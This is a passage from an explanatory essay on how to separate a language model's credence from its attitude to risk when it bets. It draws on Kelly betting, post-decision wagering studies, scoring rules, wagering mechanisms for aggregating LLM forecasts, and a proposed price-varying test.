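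A follow-up experiment with Llama gives better evidence that the history mattered. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the experimenters fixed a $70 stake, 5% when it chose one stake and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again each round. Part of this increase comes from playing longer. Llama usually quit after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change its stake.

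Under Kelly's rule, these changing stakes would imply changing probabilities. The true chance of winning was always 30%, but at the machine's odds, a stake of 10% of the balance implies a 40% chance. If that stake rises by 58% after a loss, the implied chance becomes 44%, and if it rises by 28% after a win, it becomes 42%.

Some of the change may still reflect belief. A model that thinks a win is due after a loss has raised the probability it gives to winning, and such reasoning appeared in the riskier games. But a model could also raise its stake to recover its money without changing its estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 instead cut its fraction of the Kelly stake after losses in one KellyBench run, so no single correction for past results would suit both it and models that bet more after losing.

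When a model bets on its own answers, a loss is evidence about its ability. A mistake should lower its credence on similar questions and so reduce its next stake, while chasing the loss would raise that stake. The two effects could cancel, leaving the stake unchanged even though the model's credence had fallen. Todasco's bettors faced less of this problem within a round because they learned their results only at the end.

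### Can prompts and training change the attitude?

Telling a model to be bold or cautious clearly changes its measured risk tolerance. On a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance used by Wang and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 22.7 by default, 44.6 with an aggressive prompt and 15.9 with a cautious one. The expert gambler role in Todasco's study may have influenced the stakes in a similar way.

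A model's goal can affect its risk-taking as much as its personality does. In a second game by Lee and colleagues, asking models to set their own profit target increased the rate of ruin from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised the target during play. On the slot machine, telling them to maximise their final balance did not reduce the extra ruin from variable stakes, but telling them to maximise expected value did. "Finish with as many coins as possible", a natural instruction for a betting experiment, is closer to maximising the final balance.

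Examples in the prompt were much less effective. Wang and colleagues showed models up to 40 choices made by someone with a particular utility function, but the models got no better at choosing as that person would. Lee and colleagues found that a sample game with rising stakes increased ruin in only one of six combinations of model and betting style. Copying examples in the prompt therefore explains little of the models' behaviour, though they may still imitate gamblers from their training data.

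Training can set a model's attitude to risk more precisely. Wang and colleagues trained models on choices between lotteries that followed a target utility function, such as log utility. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then made the target choice 92% of the time, when randomness in the target choices limited the maximum to 94%. With four lotteries instead of two, it made the target choice 78% of the time, against a maximum of 86%. The training changed attitudes to financial risk more than to health or social risk. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama to closely match two chosen values of β.

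Knowing a model's utility function would make it much easier to infer its probabilities from its stakes, because we could use the right formula to convert them. But both studies trained models to choose between options, and a model that picks lotteries like a Kelly bettor may not size its bets like one.

Researchers can also change a model's stakes by altering its internal activity. Lee and colleagues compared the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in rounds with unusually large and unusually small bets. Adding the difference to the model's activity raised its stakes, and removing it lowered them by about 4% of the balance in Gemma and 5% in Llama. Under Kelly's rule, at the machine's odds, that reduction would imply a fall of about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points in the chance of winning. The intervention may have changed the model's estimate of that chance, its willingness to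 take risks, or both.

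## How can belief be separated from attitude to risk?

Psychologists faced this problem before anyone asked language models to bet. In post-decision wagering, a person makes a judgement, such as whether a shape appeared on a screen, and then bets a small or large sum at even odds that the judgement was right. Navindra Persaud and two colleagues proposed the method in 2007 as a measure of awareness. People may not bother to report exactly how sure they are, and they may mean different things by "confident". But Persaud explains in *Post-decision wagering* (2009) that money gives them a reason to show what they know.

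One subject, GY, had blindsight, meaning he could accurately judge things in a part of his visual field where he was not aware of seeing anything. He did not consistently choose the larger of two wagers when these judgements were right, and Persaud and colleagues concluded that he did not know he was right.

Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher objected that loss aversion could also explain small wagers. Someone who dislikes losing has a reason to bet small even when they think they are probably right. A risk-neutral bettor has no such reason, even when only guessing.

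Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested the objection by varying the size of the bets. Thirteen people judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. As the larger sum grew, participants chose it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at telling words from non-words. Fleming and Dolan estimated that participants gave losses 2.74 times the weight of gains on average. That weight alone would make a person choose the larger bet only when their credence in their answer was above 2.74/3.74, or 0.73.

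Bigger sums also made bets on the hardest strings less informative. A measure of how well those bets separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.91 with the £1 wager to 0.50 with the £10 wager. Raising the stakes to get people to take a bet seriously can therefore make their bets worse even at ranking their answers.

Dienes and Seth (2009) compared wagers with spoken confidence in *Gambling on the unconscious*. Students memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. One group bet one or two sweets on each judgement, and the other said whether they were guessing or had some confidence. The first group bet only one sweet 63% of the time, while the second said they were guessing 46% of the time. The more risk-averse a bettor was, the less well their bets separated right judgements from wrong ones. Spoken confidence had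 no clear link with risk aversion.

In a second experiment, Dienes and Seth removed the possibility of loss. Each student chose to win a sweet either if their judgement was right or if a card they had drawn was the better of two. The card had a 50% chance of winning, so the choice showed whether the student's credence was above or below 0.5. Students chose the card only 28% of the time, and risk aversion no longer affected the measure.

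### The price at which a bettor changes sides

An ordinary bet can also give a reading that caution doesn't distort, if the bettor can choose its side and the experimenter varies the price. Suppose a bettor with credence p and wealth w buys x contracts on Yes at price q, where a negative x means contracts on No at 1 − q. Its expected utility is

U(x) = p u(w + x(1 − q)) + (1 − p) u(w − xq).

At x = 0, where the bettor has not bet, the slope of U is

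u′(w) × [p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] = u′(w)(p − q).

Since more wealth is always better, u′(w) is positive, and the slope has the same sign as p − q. If the bettor is risk-averse, u bends downwards, so U does too, and it has only one peak. That peak lies on the Yes side if the price is below p and on the No side if it is above p. A higher γ moves the peak closer to zero but never to the other side. If an experimenter raises the price of Yes until the bettor changes sides, the price at the switch equals the bettor's credence, whatever the value of γ.

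Each choice of side shows only whether the credence is above or below one price. An experimenter can halve the remaining interval with each choice, which makes it less than 0.01 wide after seven choices. With a language model, each choice should be made in a new conversation so that earlier prices don't influence later answers.

The proof assumes that the bettor can make its bets as small as it likes and has no other stake in the outcome. Another stake can move the switch away from the bettor's credence. If the bettor distorts probabilities before acting on them, the switch occurs at the distorted probability.

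A loss-averse bettor backs neither side over a range of prices. If losses count L times as much as gains, the bettor buys Yes only when the odds implied by the price of Yes are below its own odds divided by L, and buys No only when they are above its own odds multiplied by L. With a credence of 0.6 and L = 2, it buys Yes when the price of Yes is below 0.43 and No when that price is above 0.75. The credence can still be recovered because it lies exactly halfway between these two limits in log-odds.

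### Bets on a 1,024-sided die

In *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, the blogger kosti measured switch points for several models from 2025. Each model chose between two bets on a fair 1,024-sided die. Bet A paid 50 if the die landed on a prime number, and bet B paid a varying amount if it did not. kosti prompted each model to maximise its expected winnings and to answer with a single letter, without reasoning.

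There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the chance of a prime is 0.168. A model that assigns probability p to a prime should be indifferent between A and B when 50p equals (1 − p) times the payout of B. If its probability is right, it should switch from A to B when B pays about 10.09.

Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose the prime. Its switch point implied a probability of around 0.0001, which corresponds to a payout on B of only 0.005. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 switched at points that implied too many primes, and Mistral Large's results varied most. But when kosti asked for the probability directly, again without reasoning, all the models gave estimates close to the right one. GPT-4o's estimate was about 0.144, which matches a well-known approximation for the number of primes.

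The die experiment doesn't meet the conditions of the proof, because the bets pay different amounts and the model cannot choose a small stake. A chooser with no other wealth, whose utility is the square root of its winnings, would switch when B pays about 2.04. An observer would infer a probability of 0.039 from that switch, even if the chooser knew the correct probability. A γ of about 0.83 would be enough to produce Sonnet 4's switch point.

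Risk aversion is still an unlikely explanation, because the models were told to maximise expected winnings. Sonnet 4 probably picked the more likely outcome and almost entirely ignored the payouts. kosti suggests that the overestimates come from a habit of treating the two outcomes as equally likely. A bettor that ignores payouts can still have a switch point, but that point doesn't measure its credence. The models might have done much better if they had been free to reason, since the calculation is easy once a model has an estimate of p.

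### Correcting a stake with a known coin

Changing the price takes many bets. Another method uses fewer by measuring the bettor's caution on an event with a known probability and then correcting its other stakes for that caution.

Suppose a model stakes 10% of its bankroll at even odds on a coin that it knows lands heads 60% of the time. Kelly's rule reads this stake as 0.55. The odds for 0.60 are 1.5 to 1 and the odds for 0.55 are 1.22 to 1, so

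γ = log 1.5 / log 1.22 ≈ 2.0.

The model later stakes 30% on one of its own answers. Kelly's rule converts this stake to a credence of 0.65, or odds of 1.86 to 1. Raising these odds to the power γ gives about 3.5 to 1, a credence of 0.78. A half-Kelly bettor would also stake 10% on the coin, and if the model is one, its credence is 0.5 + 0.3/(2 × 0.5) = 0.80.

The two corrected readings are close here but differ more as stakes grow. For a stake of 45%, they are 0.88 and 0.95. A second coin would show which correction to use. If it lands heads 90% of the time, the half-Kelly bettor stakes 40% and the other bettor stakes 50%.

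Rounding limits the precision of this method. If the model rounds its stakes to the nearest 5%, a stake of 10% on the first coin could mean anything from 7.5% to 12.5%. The estimate of γ then ranges from 1.6 to 2.7, and the credence inferred from a 30% stake ranges from 0.73 to 0.84, even if that stake is not rounded.

With enough coins of known bias, an experimenter can find a model's credence by comparing stakes, without a formula. If a model stakes 30% on its answer and 30% on a coin that lands heads 78% of the time, its credence in the answer is 0.78 under any staking rule it applies to both. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, use the same idea to correct the probabilities people report for money. They first record what a person reports for events with known probabilities, then use that record to translate the person's other reports. The method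 fails where several probabilities lead to the same response. For example, if a model stakes nothing on any coin whose probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, a zero stake on an answer doesn't identify a single probability.

All of these corrections assume that the bettor bets on coins and on its own answers in the same way, which is open to doubt. Wang, Krajbich and colleagues (2012), in *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making*, found that people's separately measured risk aversion was uncorrelated with the risk aversion they showed in a card game. Fish and colleagues similarly found that language models' lottery choices did not predict how risky their advice was. A model may also treat a coin with stated odds as a textbook problem and calculate the Kelly stake, but use a rule of thumb when betting on its own answers. Its coin bets would then match Kelly exactly,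 so the correction would leave its other stakes unchanged even though they needed correcting.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Economists have tried to make attitudes to risk irrelevant by rewarding people with chances of winning a prize. If the only possible results are winning or not winning, anyone who wants the prize should prefer a higher chance of getting it, however much they value the prize or dislike risk.

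Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, give a short proof. An expert reports a probability r for an event. The expert's chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)²/2 if the event happens and 1 − r²/2 if it does not. For an expert with credence p, the overall chance is

1 − [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²]/2.

The expert can change only the (r − p)² term, which is zero when r equals p. The best report is therefore the expert's true credence.

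In 2009, the economist Edi Karni published a scheme that compares the event with a known chance. Lecture notes by Healy (2026) define a credence of p as being indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize with probability p, called the matching probability. In Karni's scheme, the bettor reports r and the experimenter draws a random number k between 0 and 1. If r is above k, the bettor wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise, the bettor wins the prize with probability k.

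Suppose the bettor's credence is 0.6 but it reports 0.8. The error matters only if k falls between 0.6 and 0.8. If k is 0.7, the bettor gives up a 70% chance of the prize for what it thinks is a 60% chance. Reporting too low a number can likewise only hurt the bettor. Instead of asking for a report, an experimenter can offer a list of choices between a bet on the event and a known chance of the prize that rises with each row, as *Explaining the BDM* describes. Dienes and Seth offered one row of such a list, a choice between a judgement and a card, with k fixed at 0.5.

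The best-known version is the binarized scoring rule, from Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The bettor wins a fixed prize if the error in its forecast is smaller than a random number. For a yes-or-no event, the error is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, but a different measure of error can elicit a median or an average instead. According to an early draft, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), the rule fails if the bettor has another stake in the event, as a model does when it earns points for right answers.

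Paying out an ordinary even-odds bet in chances of winning a prize would not show how confident a model is. Suppose the model has 1,000 tickets, and each one adds 0.05 percentage points to its chance of the prize. It should then maximise its expected number of tickets, which means staking all of them on any answer to which it gives a probability above 0.5. Caution no longer affects the stake, but the model bets the same amount whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.9. The squared error in the scoring rules makes the report depend on the credence, because exaggerating loses more expected tickets the further the report moves from the credence.

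### Do these schemes work on people?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule by asking people to report probabilities they had already been given. Participants learned the probability that the experimenters had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then reported it for a possible $8 prize. The instructions said that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning.

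When participants could see exactly how their reports affected their chances, 41.5% of the reports were false, compared with 21.7% when they could not. The difference was larger for probabilities other than 0.5 (52.8% against 20.3%). False reports in the group with full information tended to be too close to 0.5. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict these errors, so the errors were not simply due to the rule failing to cancel risk aversion.

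The payments explain why people are drawn to reports closer to 0.5. If the true chance of red is 0.8, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. A report of 0.7 wins 91% and 51% of the time. Switching to 0.7 looks like a good trade to someone who forgets that blue is unlikely, and it lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports to 32.5%, still well above the rate among people who saw no figures.

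Karni's scheme has a similar weakness. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that false reports increased when participants learned the details of the payments, because they misunderstood those details. Hao and Houser (2011) found that raising the known chance step by step produced more accurate reports than having participants declare a probability outright, when enough of them were naive. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

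None of these experiments used language models. A model that can reason before it answers should find the best report easily, and may avoid the students' mistakes. But it must first settle on a value of p, and an experimenter could simply ask for that value. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure awareness, lists people's desire to make money among the main advantages of wagering, and a model may have no such desire. These schemes seem most useful for models as a consistency check, in which the experimenter hides the details of the payments in half of the trials. If showing the details changes a model's reports about coins with known odds, the experimenter should not use the schemes for anything else.

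### Learning the conversion from past results

Someone who only wants good forecasts can ignore the bettor's attitude to risk and learn from outcomes how often each size of bet wins. For Todasco's bettors, this means reading each stake as the win rate of its band, from 0.739 for the smallest stakes to 0.988 for the largest. These rates necessarily match the bets that produced them, so they would need testing on new bets. Each band also needs plenty of data, because with 100 bets and a true win rate of 75%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 4 points.

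A formula needs fewer bets than a table of bands. Let ℓ be the log-odds of (1 + f)/2, the probability that Kelly's rule gives at even odds. The researcher fits

log-odds of winning = a + bℓ

to past bets. At even odds, the log-odds of a bettor's credence are γℓ. If γ is constant and the credences are calibrated, the best fit is therefore a = 0 and b = γ. The fit corrects for risk aversion without anyone having to measure it. At other prices, the same formula works if ℓ is the difference in log-odds between the Kelly reading and the price, and the log-odds of the price replace a.

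The fit also absorbs errors in the credences. Suppose one model has a γ of 2 and calibrated credences, while another has a γ of 4 and is overconfident, with log-odds twice as large as they should be. The two models place the same bets on the same answers and win equally often. For a stake of 20%, the fit gives both a forecast of 0.69. This is the first model's credence, but the second model's is 0.84. Calibrated forecasts from stakes are therefore not evidence that the fit has recovered a model's credences.

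Combining this fit with bets on coins of known probability can separate the two models. The coin bets would give a γ of 2 for the first model and 4 for the second. Dividing γ by the fitted b gives 1 and 2, the factors by which the models exaggerate their log-odds. This again requires γ to be the same for coins and answers.

Constant risk aversion doesn't describe Todasco's bets. With the starting bankroll, b would have to be at least 520 for the formula to convert the smallest stakes into a 73.9% win rate, but only 22 to 55 for it to convert the largest into 98.8%. Part of the reason is the shared bankroll, which made every stake small. Allowing a to differ from zero would improve the fit, but the formula would then no longer measure anyone's γ.

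### Training a model to wager

A researcher can also choose the payout rule and train models to bet well under it. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, did this to combine forecasts from several models. Each model outputs a prediction and a wager, and the wagers determine each prediction's weight in the combined forecast.

In an older mechanism of this kind, a model's payout is its wager multiplied by the difference between its score and the wager-weighted average score of all the models. A risk-neutral model should then wager the maximum if it expects to beat the average and nothing if it expects to do worse. The wagers used in the combined forecast would therefore show only whether each model expects to beat the average.

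Luo and colleagues add a charge that grows with the square of the wager. The payout becomes

w × (s − b − cw),

where w is the wager, s is the model's score, b is a baseline that depends only on the other models, and c is a constant. If the model expects to beat the baseline by an amount A, its expected payout is Aw − cw². This is highest at w = A/(2c), so the wager is proportional to the expected advantage. The model's best prediction is always its true credence, whatever it wagers and whatever the others do.

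Each model's wagers came from a small additional network, not from text the model wrote. This network took the model's internal activity as input and learned from the payouts how much to wager. On four question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark, the combined forecasts matched those of methods that train the weights centrally with access to all the models' internal activity or private information.

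A learned wager measures a model's expected advantage over the others, which is different from its credence. With a quadratic score, a model that gives an event a 90% probability has no expected advantage over others that also predict 90%, so it should wager nothing. If its information shows that the others all predict 60%, it should wager a positive amount, even though its credence is still 90%. The credence therefore can't be worked out from the wager alone, but Luo and colleagues get it from the model's separate prediction.

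The squared charge could also make a risk-neutral model's stakes informative in an ordinary even-odds bet. Suppose a model with 1,000 coins pays a fee of S²/2,000 to stake S coins. If its credence in winning is p, its expected gain is (2p − 1)S − S²/2,000, which peaks at S = 1,000(2p − 1), the Kelly stake. With a credence of 0.6, it stakes 200 coins and pays a fee of 20. The fee removes a nearly risk-neutral model's reason to stake everything, but a risk-averse model would still stake too little, because the bet is a form of the quadratic scoring rule.

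### A test that could find both unknowns

Stakes at several prices can reveal both a bettor's credence and their attitude to risk, but a single stake at even odds can't. In the table, three bettors each stake 30% of their bankroll at even odds, for different reasons.

| Price of Yes | Full Kelly, credence 0.65 | Half Kelly, credence 0.80 | γ = 2, credence 0.775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63% on Yes | 39% on Yes | 26% on Yes |
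| 0.25 | 53% on Yes | 37% on Yes | 36% on Yes |
| 0.50 | 30% on Yes | 30% on Yes | 30% on Yes |
| 0.70 | 7% on No | 17% on Yes | 13% on Yes |
| 0.90 | 28% on No | 6% on No | 6% on No |

At a price of 0.70, only the first bettor has changed sides, which shows that it is less sure than the other two, not just more willing to bet. The other two behave almost identically at most prices but differ at the low price of 0.05.

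The calculation takes two steps. The researcher first converts each stake into a Kelly reading, k. For a fractional Kelly bettor,

k = λp + (1 − λ)q,

and for a bettor with constant relative risk aversion,

log-odds of k = (log-odds of p)/γ + (1 − 1/γ) × log-odds of q.

Both are straight lines, so two prices are enough to solve for the two unknowns. Testing more prices shows which line fits better. The half-Kelly bettor's stakes give readings of 0.65 at a price of 0.50 and 0.75 at a price of 0.70. The reading rises half as fast as the price, so λ is 0.5, and solving 0.65 = 0.5p + 0.25 gives p = 0.80.

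A researcher could run the test on a language model using 100 claims with known answers, offering bets on each claim at nine prices and repeating each price in ten separate conversations, for 9,000 bets in all. The claims could be the model's own earlier answers, presented without attribution. In each conversation, the model would start with 1,000 coins and could stake any amount, including zero, on either side of a single bet. It could reason before betting and would earn nothing for the answers themselves. The order of Yes and No would vary.

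Caution and deference to the price can produce identical stakes, so the prompt should state that the price was drawn at random. A random price deserves no weight, unlike the price in the Metaculus test by Pal and colleagues, which was a real forecast and deserved some. If the stakes still give a λ of 0.5 with a random price, caution becomes the more likely explanation, although a model could also defer to prices out of habit.

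Experimenters should run the same test on coins with known odds, as a control. If a coin has a 60% chance of heads, a model should switch from backing heads to backing tails when the price of heads rises past 0.60. A model like Sonnet 4, which backed the likelier side of the die at almost any payout, would fail this check, so its stakes on other claims could not be turned into credences. Some models would fail in simpler ways. When Pal and colleagues priced heads on a fair coin at 0.25 and told models to maximise linear utility, Gemma 2 9B put all of its $100 on tails, even though heads was underpriced.

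A risk-neutral model would stake 1,000 coins at every price above or below its credence. Its stakes would give γ = 0, but the price at which it switched sides would still locate its credence. Repeating part of the test with the squared fee would show whether the model can also express that credence through the size of a bet.

A model's credences may vary between conversations, so it should not count as inconsistent if it backs Yes in six of ten conversations at the same price. The researcher can estimate the price at which the model backs each side half of the time, and report how wide a range of prices produces mixed answers. The researcher can then test calibration separately by comparing the credences with the outcomes of the claims.

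The most useful comparison would be between the γ or λ fitted to bets on coins and the value fitted to bets on claims. If the two match, a few coin bets would be enough to correct a model's stakes in later experiments with similar prompts. If they differ, that correction is unreliable, and a researcher who wants the model's credence has to vary the price of the bet for every question.
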